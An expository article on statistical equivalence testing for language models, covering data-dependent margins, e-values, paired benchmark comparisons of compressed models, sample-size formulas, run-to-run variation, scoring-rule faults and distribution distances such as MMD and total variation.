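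European drug regulators also let an applicant narrow a margin after seeing the result, but not widen it. In an example from their 2001 advice, a study with limits of 0.80 to 1.25 yields an interval of 0.90 to 1.15, and the applicant may claim the narrower range. If the interval had been 0.75 to 1.20, the applicant could not have widened the limits to fit. Campbell and Gustafson worry that this rewards anyone who declares the widest possible margin and shrinks it later. Shrinking the margin is sound, because an interval supports every margin that contains it. But a developer who declared a wide margin can still advertise a pass when the result is poor, so readers should look at the interval before the verdict.

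A researcher without a defensible margin can still report which differences the data rule out. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied the effect of switching to a newer version of the language model that scores research proposals. They tested whether giving both versions the same background facts would bring their scores closer together. The gap changed by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data excluded a change of 0.143 or more. They call that figure an exclusion bound, not a declaration of equivalence, because they derived it from the data. In a smaller experiment with 33 proposals, the bound was 0.427 standard deviations. They treat that result as inconclusive because a change that large could matter.

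### What a data-dependent margin guarantees

Koobs and Koning favor reporting a bound of this kind instead of a verdict, and they show that its guarantee also covers decisions. If the tester fixes the error level at 5% in advance and larger differences never reduce the user's loss, that loss will exceed the loss calculated at the bound at most 5% of the time. This holds whatever the user decides, even if she decides after seeing the data.

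The compressed model from the earlier example had an observed difference of 0.4 points, a standard error of 0.6 and a bound of 1.4. A clinic that sends it 1,000 questions a month should expect at most 14 extra errors, and a search company that sends 10 million should expect at most 140,000. The clinic may accept the model while the search company rejects it, and the developer doesn't have to guess the right margin for either. According to Koobs and Koning, a pass or fail at a fixed margin is enough only if the loss depends solely on which side of the margin the difference falls. An example would be a contract with a penalty for a drop of more than 2 points.

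The 5% guarantee holds only if the level is chosen before seeing the data. With the same data, the bound is 1.8 points at the 1% level and 0.9 at the 20% level. A developer who wants to advertise "less than 1 point" could compare these bounds and choose the 20% level. Because she chose it based on the data, 20% would no longer describe her chance of error.

Koobs and Koning fix this with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number computed from the data whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. An ordinary test at the 5% level is a crude e-value that equals 20 if it rejects and 0 if it doesn't. For each possible margin, the tester computes an e-value against the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. The bound at level α is the smallest margin whose e-value reaches 1/α.

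They also give an e-value version of TOST, which uses the smaller of two one-sided e-values. For the compressed model, with e-values designed for a true difference of zero, the bounds are:

| Error level | Bound if the level is fixed in advance | Bound if the level may depend on the data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Being free to choose the level later makes the bound about half a point looser here. The guarantee is also weaker than the table may suggest. If the developer picks a level after seeing the data, the probability of error at that level, divided by the level, averages at most 1 over the levels she might pick, but it can exceed 1 for a particular level. For example, if she chooses 1% half the time and 10% the other half, the guarantee still holds when her 1% bounds are never wrong and her 10% bounds are wrong 20% of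 the time. So a reader who sees only a 10% bound cannot conclude that such bounds are wrong at most 10% of the time.

Testers can also combine e-values by multiplying them if their data are independent. If one auditor obtains an e-value of 5 for a 2-point margin and another obtains 6, neither has reached the 20 needed at the 5% level. The product is 30, so together they have shown at that level that the difference is below 2 points. Multiplying e-values from two analyses of the same data is not valid, but testers can average them using weights fixed in advance.

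## Testing one benchmark score

The earlier sample sizes were for a test in which each model answers its own random sample of questions. With a 2-point margin and both models at 75% accuracy, that test requires about 8,000 questions per model. A tester who gives both models the same questions usually needs far fewer, because the models tend to get the same questions right and wrong.

### Both models answer the same questions

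Suppose an original model and its compressed version answer the same 2,000 questions, with these results:

| | Compressed right | Compressed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 1,400 | 104 |
| Original wrong | 96 | 400 |

The original scores 75.2% and the compressed model 74.8%, a net difference of −0.4 points. The discordance rate, the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, is 200/2,000, or 10%.

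To find the standard error, give each question a value of +1 if only the compressed model is right, −1 if only the original is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the difference in accuracy, δ. The average of their squares is the discordance rate, p_d, because the square is 1 exactly when the models disagree. The variance is therefore p_d − δ², and

SE = √((p_d − δ²) / n).

Here the standard error is 0.71 points and the 90% interval runs from −1.6 to 0.8, so the models match at a 2-point margin. A tester who treated the paired answers as two separate samples would get a standard error of 1.37 points and an interval from −2.7 to 1.9, and so would fail to show a match.

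When two models have nearly the same accuracy, δ² is negligible and the discordance rate alone determines the precision. Two models that are each right 75% of the time, independently of each other, would disagree on 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of questions, which is in effect what the unpaired formula assumes. If they disagree on only 10%, pairing reduces the number of questions needed by a factor of almost four.

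McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired answers, checks whether the questions that only one model answers correctly split evenly between the two models. A split of 104 to 96 is nowhere near significant, but a nonsignificant result does not show that the models match. Conversely, a significant difference can still be small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, compares each model's scores in the two languages on 900 matched puzzles. McNemar's test detects a gap for four of 12 models, but a paired equivalence test with a 10-point margin passes all 12, because those four gaps are at most 4.8 points.

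### How often compressed models disagree with their originals

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects published question-by-question results for compressed models and their originals. It includes 1,707 comparisons, each of one model pair on one task, for models with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median discordance rate, which Singh calls churn, was 12.0%, but the median net change in accuracy was only 2.2 points.

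In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same score as the original, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. The most extreme case was a geography test with 198 questions, on which compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right.

Singh concludes that a net change in accuracy says little about how much a model's behavior changed. That is correct, but the factor of five is not a property of compression, because it depends on how long the tests are. If compression left a model's true accuracy unchanged, the observed net change would be due to chance, and its typical (median) size would be

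0.67 × √(p_d / n).

The newer part of Singh's collection has 309 comparisons from one vendor, with a median discordance rate of 4.8% and a median net change of 0.9 points. Most of them use short tasks from the BBH reasoning suite, and one of these tasks has 250 questions. With 250 questions and a discordance rate of 4.8%, chance alone would produce a typical net change of 0.9 points. With four times as many questions, the typical net change from chance would be half as large, so the ratio of discordance to net change would double.

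The short tests also explain why most of the comparisons are inconclusive. Among the 1,398 older comparisons, which involve compressed models that volunteers published around 2023, Singh could show equivalence within 2 points in 4.9% and a significant difference in 26.5%. Among the newer ones, the figures were 17.2% and 6.1%. In more than two thirds of each group, Singh could show neither.

### How many questions a match requires

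For a paired test with a true difference of zero, Singh calculates the number of questions as

n = p_d × (z(1 − α) + z(1 − β))² / m²,

where α is 5%, m is the margin and β is the acceptable chance that an equal model fails. For 80% power, the two z values are 1.645 and 0.842.

Singh's main example compares two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both store a model's weights in 4 bits. Singh applied them to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested the results on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Averaged over five versions of each compressed model, GPTQ scored 74.28% and AWQ 73.70%. The difference was 0.58 points and the discordance rate 17.66%. For a 2-point margin, the formula gives

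0.1766 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.02² = 2,730 problems.

A sample of 2,730 problems is too small for 80% power. Its standard error is 0.80 points, so the margin is 2.49 standard errors and the power at zero difference is 2Φ(2.49 − 1.645) − 1, or 60%. As with separate samples of questions, the second term in the sample-size formula should be z(1 − β/2), or 1.282, because an equal model can fail the test by scoring either too high or too low. That gives about 3,780 problems.

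In an appendix on the method, Singh derives the paired standard deviation and explains that the first term uses a one-sided value because TOST runs each of its tests at 5%. Singh had noticed that the project's software used the two-sided value, which would have inflated every requirement by 27%. The appendix gives no reason for the choice of the second term. Using z(1 − β) is nearly right if the true difference lies well to one side of zero, because then only one of the two tests is likely to fail. But m must then be the distance from the true difference to the nearer margin, whereas Singh assumes a true difference of zero. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) derive the version with 1.282 and confirm its accuracy in simulations.

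The correction raises all of Singh's requirements by 39%. The table shows some of them for a 2-point margin.

| Benchmark | Median discordance | Singh's requirement | Requirement for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
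| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

Singh points out that MMLU requires more questions than GPQA, although GPQA is harder, and concludes that the number required depends on discordance rather than difficulty. The formula supports this. But the table is a poor guide to the benchmarks, because the MMLU and GSM8K figures all seem to come from the older compressed models and the GPQA and MuSR figures all from the newer ones, judging by the number of comparisons for each benchmark. The gap between MMLU and GPQA may therefore be due more to better compression than to the questions. A tester should run a small pilot to measure the discordance rate of her own two models.

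In the Qwen example, a test with 1,000 problems could not have shown a match. At a discordance rate of 17.66%, the 90% interval extends 2.2 points on either side of the observed difference, so it cannot fit inside a 2-point margin. Using all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set would raise the power to only about 7%. If the true difference is 0.58 points, as observed, reaching 80% power would take about 5,400 problems. With the existing test set, the margin would have to be at least about 3.4 points to give 80% power, even if the methods were exactly equal.

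### Several answers to each question

A tester who runs out of questions can sometimes ask each one more than once. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of noise in a benchmark score. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise comes from random sampling, which can change the model's answer to the same question. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the prediction noise.

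Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, the noise from sampling a model's answers (prediction noise) is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions (data noise). On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the typical standard error of the difference between two models' scores was about 6 points without pairing and 4 with it. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers together reduced it to 1 or 2 points.

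Suppose the two Qwen models sampled their answers, and the standard error from data noise was half of that from prediction noise. (Wang found that it was typically less than half on the mathematics benchmark MATH500.) Prediction noise would then account for 0.141 of the total variance of 0.177, and data noise for 0.035. With ten answers per problem from each model, the variance would fall to 0.035 + 0.014 = 0.049, and 80% power would take about 1,060 problems, which GSM8K can supply. Each model would have to generate 10,600 answers instead of 3,780, but computation is often easier to obtain than new problems.

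Prediction noise also contributes to discordance, because a model that samples its answers will answer some questions differently from one run to the next. A tester can measure this by running the original model twice. If those two runs differ on 8% of the questions, and the original and compressed models differ on 10%, compression accounts for much less than the full 10%.

### What developers report

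Singh also examined 17 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent or nearly equivalent to its original. The claims came from research papers, model documentation and vendors' websites. One was ineligible because the quotation recorded for it did not appear in the source. Language models extracted the details of each claim and Singh resolved the discrepancies, but no second person checked the result.

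None of the remaining 16 sources set a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a number measured afterward. None released question-by-question results for the tasks behind its claim, although three did so for other tasks. Without those results, outsiders can't run a paired test.

Singh could not assess five claims numerically, usually because the source omitted basic information such as the number of questions or the original model's score. Singh estimated the discordance rate for the other 11 from similar comparisons in the collection, and found that ten had enough questions for a 2-point margin. These question counts often combine several benchmarks, so individual benchmarks may still have had too few questions.

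The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 questions when the formula called for 2,010. Singh treats this case as unresolved because 1,364 questions would have been enough at the low end of the plausible discordance rates. The corrected formula raises that lower figure to about 1,890, so the paper used too few questions at every discordance rate Singh considered. The other ten still have enough. Singh stresses that a claim can be true even if the evaluation was too small to support it.

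Based on these findings, Singh proposes that anyone who claims equivalence should do five things:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the discordance rate beside the net difference.
4. State how many questions the test used and how many it required.
5. Release the result for every question.

The last item is the most valuable, because a reader with the individual results can do the second and third herself, using any margin. The files are only a few megabytes for a benchmark with a few thousand questions. The fourth item matters mainly for planning, since the width of the interval already shows whether the test was long enough. A report could meet all five conditions and still mislead if it generalized from a single training run or used a faulty scoring rule. Singh's own experiments show how much both problems can matter.

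### Questions or training runs

As with retrained models, thousands of questions can support a claim about two particular models but not about a method. To support a claim about a method, the tester has to run the method several times and treat each run as one observation.

GPTQ and AWQ both use sample text to decide how to round a model's weights. Singh drew five samples of 128 passages each from the same collection of web pages and ran both methods on each sample. The experiment tested four Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight model-benchmark pairs, changing the sample changed which method scored higher.

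This criterion is easy to meet when two methods are close. If they were equally good on average, five independent samples would all favor the same one only one time in 16. The size of the variation is more telling. In seven of the eight cases, at least one method's score varied between samples by at least the average gap between the methods. A developer who compresses a model once with each method can therefore easily pick the worse method. Averages over all five samples were more stable. When Singh resampled both the text samples and the questions, the ranking of the averages reversed less than 5% of the time in six of the eight cases.

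The five differences can also be used in an equivalence test. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, GPTQ's lead over AWQ was 2.2, 1.6, −2.3, 0.2 and 1.2 points. The mean is 0.58, the standard error is 0.79 and the critical value from the t distribution is 2.13, so the 90% interval runs from −1.1 to 2.3. Because the interval extends above 2, the methods have not been shown to match within 2 points. For the same model on MMLU, the interval runs from 0.2 to 1.1, so GPTQ is slightly better but the methods match within 2 points.

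More questions would hardly narrow the MMLU interval. In all four MMLU cases, the standard deviation between text samples, for the method that varied more, was at least 1.6 times the standard error from the choice of questions. With enough test data, even two runs of the same recipe can differ significantly. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained the same language model design with two random seeds, and the losses differed by 0.013, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.021.

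Knopov and Shvai studied how many runs are needed to support a claim about a method. Their first example compares two ways of training an image model to recognize unfamiliar images, with two runs of each. The methods differed by 0.56 points on a 100-point scale, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.8. The margin for treating the methods as equivalent was 1 point, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −3.2 to 4.3. In simulations with the same amount of variation, two identical methods passed such an equivalence test only about 3% of the time.

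If σ is the standard deviation between runs and k is the number of runs per method, the interval extends

t × σ × √(2/k)

on either side of the observed difference, where t is the critical value with 2(k − 1) degrees of freedom. At a standard deviation of 0.8 points, three runs per method give ±1.4 points and ten give ±0.6. For a 1-point margin and 80% power, Knopov and Shvai calculate that each method needs 12 runs, assuming that the methods are truly equal.

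An interval that accounts only for the choice of questions can be far too narrow for such a claim. In one set of simulations by Knopov and Shvai, where results varied widely between runs, intervals meant to contain the true difference between methods 95% of the time did so only about 53% of the time. Adding runs did not help, because the calculation still left out this variation.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the task. Knopov and Shvai analyzed 25 separately pretrained versions of BERT, an older language model, on three language tasks. The standard deviation between versions was 0.2 points on the first task, 0.5 on the second and 6.1 on the third. For a 1-point margin, the first two tasks require about five runs per method, which is the minimum Knopov and Shvai recommend in any case. The third requires 636 runs per method, so showing a match within 1 point on that task is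 unrealistic.

A developer who does not know the standard deviation can estimate it from a pilot, but estimates from small pilots are often too low. Knopov and Shvai tried this with 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. When they planned each test from a pilot of five runs per method, the tests reached a power of only 60 to 66% instead of 80%. A few of the classifiers had trained badly, and small pilots often included none of them. Planning from the upper 80% confidence limit for the variance raised the power to 78 to 80%, but required about 50% more runs.

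Pairing runs helps less than pairing questions. In two comparisons of training settings for image classifiers, Knopov and Shvai found that runs with the same seed were no more alike than runs with different seeds, so matching the seeds would not have reduced the number of runs needed.

If a model answers the same 1,000 problems in every run, the variation between runs does not measure how its scores would change on another 1,000. Wang notes that measuring this variation alone is enough only for someone who cares about those particular problems. To make a claim about new runs and new questions, the tester has to include both sources of variation in the standard error.

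### Scoring faults larger than the difference

All these calculations assume that the scoring is sound. Singh found a case where it wasn't, using the uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A widely used testing program has two rules for finding the final answer in a GSM8K response. The strict rule requires a number directly after four hash marks, so it rejected the model's answers when they had a dollar sign before the number, as they often did. On the same 1,000 responses, accuracy was 0.232 under the strict rule and 0.566 under the more flexible one. This 33-point gap is more than 16 times the 2-point margin.

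Other settings also affected the scores. Singh changed them one at a time on 200 GSM8K problems and 400 MMLU questions, keeping the model fixed. Turning off the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn starts and ends, lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points but raised the MMLU score by 4.5. On 32% of the GSM8K problems, it changed whether the model's answer was correct, compared with an average of 29% for compression. Singh presents this as an exploratory study of one model, so the effects may differ in size on other models.

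The choice of scoring rule can matter just as much outside mathematics benchmarks. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as mathematics tutors, scored 2,250 tutoring dialogues both by strict matching and with a judge. 949 dialogues counted as successes only with the judge, and 67 only by strict matching. The success rate was therefore 39 percentage points higher with the judge.

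Using the same faulty rule for both models can still hide a real difference. The strict rule accepted only 41% of the answers that the flexible rule accepted. If it accepted the same share for both models, a true gap of 3 points would shrink to about 1.2, and with enough questions the models would pass at a 2-point margin. The rule can also create a false difference. If compression made a model stop writing dollar signs, its score would rise even though its mathematics had not improved.

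Singh excluded 36 published comparisons because the original and compressed models had no questions in common. A reader who saw only the total scores could not have noticed this. A tester can prevent it by checking that every prompt is identical for both models. To catch scoring faults, she should read some of the responses on which the models disagree and some that the scoring rule marked wrong for both, since a rule that rejects correct answers from both models does not raise the discordance rate.

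## Testing many scores and whole output distributions

A claim that two models match in general has to cover many endpoints, such as how often they refuse requests, invent facts or write insecure code. A tester can run an equivalence test on each one or try to compare everything the models might write.

### When every endpoint must pass

If the developer claims a match only when every endpoint passes, the tester can run each test at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests, as makers of generic drugs do. But requiring every endpoint to pass reduces the overall power. If a modified model truly equals its reference on 20 endpoints, each test has 80% power and the results are independent, the model has only a 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, chance of passing all 20.

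To bring the overall figure back to 80%, each test needs a power of 0.8^(1/20), or 98.9%. In the sample-size formula for a true difference of zero, z(1 − β/2) then rises from 1.282 to 2.54, and the sample grows by a factor of

((1.645 + 2.54) / (1.645 + 1.282))² = 2.04.

For a 2-point margin and models that are right 75% of the time, that means 16,400 questions per model on each endpoint instead of 8,000. Adding more endpoints raises the requirement only slowly:

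| Endpoints | Power needed on each | Questions per endpoint, relative to a single endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 98.9% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 99.98% | 3.3 |

Results on different endpoints are rarely independent. A tester who doesn't know how they are related can plan for 99% power on each of the 20 endpoints. The chance that at least one fails is then at most 20 × 1% = 20%, however the results are related, and the sample is still only 2.1 times as large.

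The test needs more questions when the models truly differ. If they differ by 1 point on all 20 endpoints, each endpoint needs 58,000 questions instead of 23,200. A single endpoint near the margin can also make the whole claim fail. Suppose 19 true differences are zero and one is 1.5 points. With 16,400 questions per endpoint, the model passes on that endpoint 27% of the time and on all 20 only 22% of the time, although every true difference is within the margin.

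A correction for multiple testing is necessary when each pass counts as a separate claim. A developer who reports that her model is "equivalent on 18 of 20 endpoints" is making 18 such claims. If all 20 true differences were exactly at the equivalence margin, one endpoint would pass by chance on average.

*PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the internal activations of tool-calling language models, corrects for making five equivalence claims by running each one-sided test at 1% instead of 5%. This amounts to checking a 98% interval instead of a 90% one. All five intervals fit within a margin of 7 points. The paper treats this result as exploratory because a reviewer suggested the margin after the researchers had seen the main outcomes.

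The puzzle benchmark *NOLLI* uses Holm's method for its 12 models. This method multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11 and so on, and gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction with a little more power. When the researchers treated the English and Korean puzzles as separate samples, the largest corrected p-value was 0.0003. The claim that all 12 models are equivalent would not have needed the correction, but the correction helps a reader who is interested in just one of them.

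Getting a large enough sample is therefore easier than choosing endpoints that cover what matters. Even a list of 1,000 endpoints can omit the behavior that changed. Makers of biosimilars face the same difficulty when choosing which quality attributes to compare.

Changes can also appear where a developer doesn't expect them. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 samples of computer code. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages had changed enough for their test to detect the difference more than half the time. A tester who had listed only coding endpoints would have missed this change.

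### Maximum mean discrepancy

A comparison of whole output distributions needs no list of endpoints, but it does need a measure of distance. One option is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two outputs are. If X and X′ are independent outputs of the reference model and Y and Y′ are independent outputs of the modified model, then

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

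where E stands for the average. If the models behave alike, two outputs from different models are on average as similar as two from the same model, and the terms cancel.

A simple kernel equals 1 if two outputs are both refusals or both non-refusals, and 0 otherwise. If the reference model refuses 90% of the time, two of its outputs agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. For a modified model that refuses 80% of the time, the probability is 0.68. An output from the reference agrees with one from the modified model with probability 0.74. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is then 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02, so the MMD is about 0.14.

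Liu and Gandy use the MMD as the distance in their reversed hypotheses, with a margin θ. They estimate the MMD by averaging the kernel over pairs of sampled outputs, and give two ways to decide whether the estimate is far enough below θ.

The normal version computes

z = √N × (estimated MMD² − θ²) / s,

where N is the total number of outputs and s is an estimate of variability, obtained by leaving out one output at a time. The tester declares a match if z is −1.645 or lower.

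The bootstrap version relies on the triangle inequality. The true distance between the models is at most the estimated distance plus two sampling errors, one for each model. Each error is the distance between a model's sample and the distribution it came from. The tester cannot observe these errors, so she simulates them by drawing a new sample with replacement from each model's outputs, measuring the MMD between the new sample and the original, and adding the two results. After many repetitions, she sets η to the value that 95% of the sums fall below. She declares a match if the estimate plus η is less than θ. The estimate plus η is also an upper bound on the distance, which she can report for readers who prefer a different margin.

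The normal version has more power but is unreliable at small margins. As the true distance approaches zero, the estimate stops following a normal distribution, and s can be too small. Liu and Gandy drew 200 values from a standard normal distribution and compared them with normal distributions whose means were shifted. They set the margin at the distance produced by a shift of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.6. When the true distance was close to the margin, the normal version found equivalence too often, especially at the smallest margins. The bootstrap version's error rate stayed within 5%.

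Those tests used the kernel Stein discrepancy, a relative of MMD for references with a known formula. A similar experiment with MMD gave the same pattern, as did a test on images of handwritten digits, in which the reference was images of 1s and the other distribution mixed in 3s. In another experiment, with a 50-dimensional statistical model, both versions stayed within the limit. Liu and Gandy repeated each setting only 100 times, so a true error rate of 5% could easily have been measured as anything from 1% to 10%. Still, a developer who wants others to trust her claim should use the bootstrap version.

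### What an MMD margin means

A margin of 2 percentage points has an obvious meaning, but a margin of 0.1 on the MMD scale doesn't. The same two distributions can be near or far depending on the kernel. Liu and Gandy's MMD experiments use a Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/(2λ²)), in which λ sets how close two values must be to count as similar. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 0.3, the MMD is:

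| λ | MMD |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.131 |
| 10 | 0.030 |

At a margin of 0.1, the distributions are equivalent for the first and third values of λ but not for the second. Liu and Gandy set λ to the median distance between data points, so the meaning of a given margin also changes between datasets.

For text, the kernel determines which differences the test can detect. Gao and colleagues discuss several kernels for detecting whether a company that hosts a language model has altered it. If the kernel checks only whether each output passes an automatic grader, the test only compares accuracy. The one-hot kernel equals 1 if two outputs are identical and 0 otherwise. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two outputs have the same token (the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step).

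The Hamming kernel worked best. With an average of ten outputs for each of 25 prompts, it detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, but it was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It also compares only how often each token appears at each position. For example, one model might answer "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, while another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Both produce each word half the time at each position, so the MMD with this kernel is zero, even though the models never give the same answer.

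The one-hot kernel's MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but very different models may still have a small MMD, so the kernel doesn't fully avoid this problem. Suppose two models each choose evenly among a million texts and have no text in common. Their MMD is √(2/1,000,000) = 0.0014. In a sample of n outputs from each model, nearly all the texts are different, so the estimated distance is about √(2/n) and the sampling error for each model is about 1/√n. The estimated distance plus the two sampling errors is about 3.4/√n. With 4,700 outputs per model, this total falls below 0.05, and the models pass the bootstrap equivalence test at that margin.

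Liu and Gandy suggest deriving the margin from the test's power. In the simplest case, θ is the smallest margin at which two identical distributions would pass at least 80% of the time. For the two models with no text in common, this margin is about 4/√n, which is 0.4 with 100 outputs and 0.04 with 10,000. They would pass at either size, since 3.4/√n is always less than 4/√n. Because the margin widens as the number of outputs falls, this rule restores the advantage of small tests that equivalence testing is meant to remove. Liu and Gandy acknowledge that margins chosen this way still need a more intuitive interpretation.

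A tester who uses MMD can make its values easier to interpret by first measuring the distance from the reference to a modified model she would accept and to one she would not. Gao and colleagues did something similar when they tested commercial services in the summer of 2024. Some of the services were further from the weights Meta had released than an entirely different language model would have been. The test flagged 11 of the 31 services as differing from those weights, but this does not show that the other 20 matched.

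### More possible outputs than anyone can sample

Unlike MMD, total variation distance has a natural unit. It is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all possible outputs x, where P and Q are the two models' probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the models in the probability of any event. If it is 0.01, the models' averages on any score that rates each output from 0 to 1 can differ by at most one percentage point. An upper bound on this distance therefore limits the difference in every such score for the prompts in question, including scores nobody thought of.

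The distance between two output distributions is hard to estimate from samples. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of samples needed when there are n possible outputs. Telling whether two unknown distributions are equal or far apart takes about n^(2/3) samples, while telling whether they are close or far apart takes about n/log n. With a million possible outputs, that is about 10,000 and 72,000 samples respectively, ignoring constants and the exact distances.

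Testing a claim about a compressed or unlearned model requires the second task. A test designed for the first task is guaranteed to distinguish identical distributions from distant ones, but that guarantee doesn't cover a model that is close to its reference but not identical.

The sample size depends heavily on which distances count as close and far. Let a be the largest distance that counts as close and b the smallest that counts as far, both on Canonne and colleagues' scale, which is twice the total variation distance. When a is larger than b², the sample size is multiplied by about (a/b²)². If a is 0.05 and b is 0.1, the factor is 25, and the test needs about 1.8 million samples, more than the number of possible outputs.

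A language model has far more than a million possible outputs. Gao and colleagues note that Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and that users often ask for 250 tokens at a time, which allows about 10^1277 different outputs. Most of these are gibberish with almost no probability, but testing would be infeasible even if only two tokens were plausible at each position. There would then be 2^250, or about 10^75, plausible outputs, and even the easier task would take about 10^50 samples.

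These results apply to distributions with any structure. In *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning*, Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2020) found much more efficient tests for several families with a simple known form, such as multivariate normal distributions, but nobody has such a description of a language model's output.

Using a different distance between distributions doesn't help much. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017) compared five distances in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*. For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) over outputs x from P, no fixed number of samples is enough even to tell whether P and Q are equal or far apart, because an output too rare to appear in any sample can still make the divergence large.

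The exception is the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of (P(x) − Q(x))². Detecting a distance of ε takes about 1/ε² samples, however many outputs are possible. But the ℓ2 distance is the same as the MMD with a one-hot kernel, and by that measure two models with no text in common were only 0.0014 apart. The test needs few samples because differences spread thinly over many outputs barely affect the distance, but this is how models' distributions over long texts differ.

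### Reading the probabilities instead

The tester can also compute how likely a language model is to produce a given text, which makes an accurate estimate possible with far fewer samples. She draws a text x from the reference model and runs both models over it, multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens to get P(x) for the reference and Q(x) for the modified model. She records 1 − Q(x)/P(x), or 0 if Q(x) is larger than P(x). For example, if the modified model is three quarters as likely as the reference to produce the text, she records 0.25. The average of these values over all texts from the reference is exactly the total variation distance.

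Since every value lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error. With N texts, the probability that the observed average falls short of the true distance by ε or more is at most

exp(−2Nε²).

Setting this to 5% with ε = 0.01 gives N = ln(20)/0.0002, or about 15,000 texts. The formula does not depend on text length or vocabulary size. The tester declares a match if the observed average plus 0.01 is below her margin. For texts of 500 tokens, the reference must generate about 7.5 million tokens and both models must score them, which is a modest job for a developer.

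*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares how many queries the estimate needs with different kinds of access. If a tester can read the exact probabilities for the next token with each query, she needs on the order of L/ε² queries for texts of L tokens. If she can only sample the next token after any beginning she chooses, the paper's best method needs about L²K/ε² queries, where K is the largest number of tokens that can come next. With 500 tokens and K = 20, that is 10,000 times as many. A developer who wants outsiders to check her claim should therefore let them read the probabilities.

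The probabilities must also be the ones the model uses when it generates text. A server that handles many requests together can return slightly different probabilities for the same text each time. This noise makes a model look different from itself, so Price and colleagues scored each text repeatedly and averaged the results. They also found that the built-in scoring functions of two popular programs for running models did not follow the same steps as text generation. One program's function gave zero probability to 37% of the texts it had just generated. They instead forced each program to generate the given text again, token by token, and recorded the probabilities.

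### Small differences add up

In the same study, Price and colleagues ran a small Qwen model with identical weights in vLLM and SGLang. The comparison is so strict that the two versions would fail to match at any ordinary margin. For 500-token responses to one prompt, the total variation distance between them was 0.586. About half of this came from responses containing a token that one program had excluded, because each program kept only the 20 most likely tokens at every step. Scoring the same responses with other batch sizes changed the estimate to 0.363 or 0.423.

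Small differences between the models accumulate over a long text. The KL divergence for a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, measured in nats when using natural logarithms. If the models differ by 0.01 nats per token, the total, κ, is 5 nats over 500 tokens.

To convert κ into a total variation distance, consider the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x). It is the sum of many small terms, so it is approximately normal, with a variance of 2κ and a mean of κ for texts from the reference or −κ for texts from the modified model. The distance is the difference between the probabilities that this logarithm is positive in the two cases:

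distance ≈ 2Φ(√(κ/2)) − 1.

For κ = 5 this gives 2Φ(1.58) − 1, or 0.89. The table shows other cases.

| Divergence per token (nats) | Distance over 50 tokens | Distance over 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | above 0.99 |

To stay within 0.01 over 500 tokens, the models could differ by less than a millionth of a nat per token.

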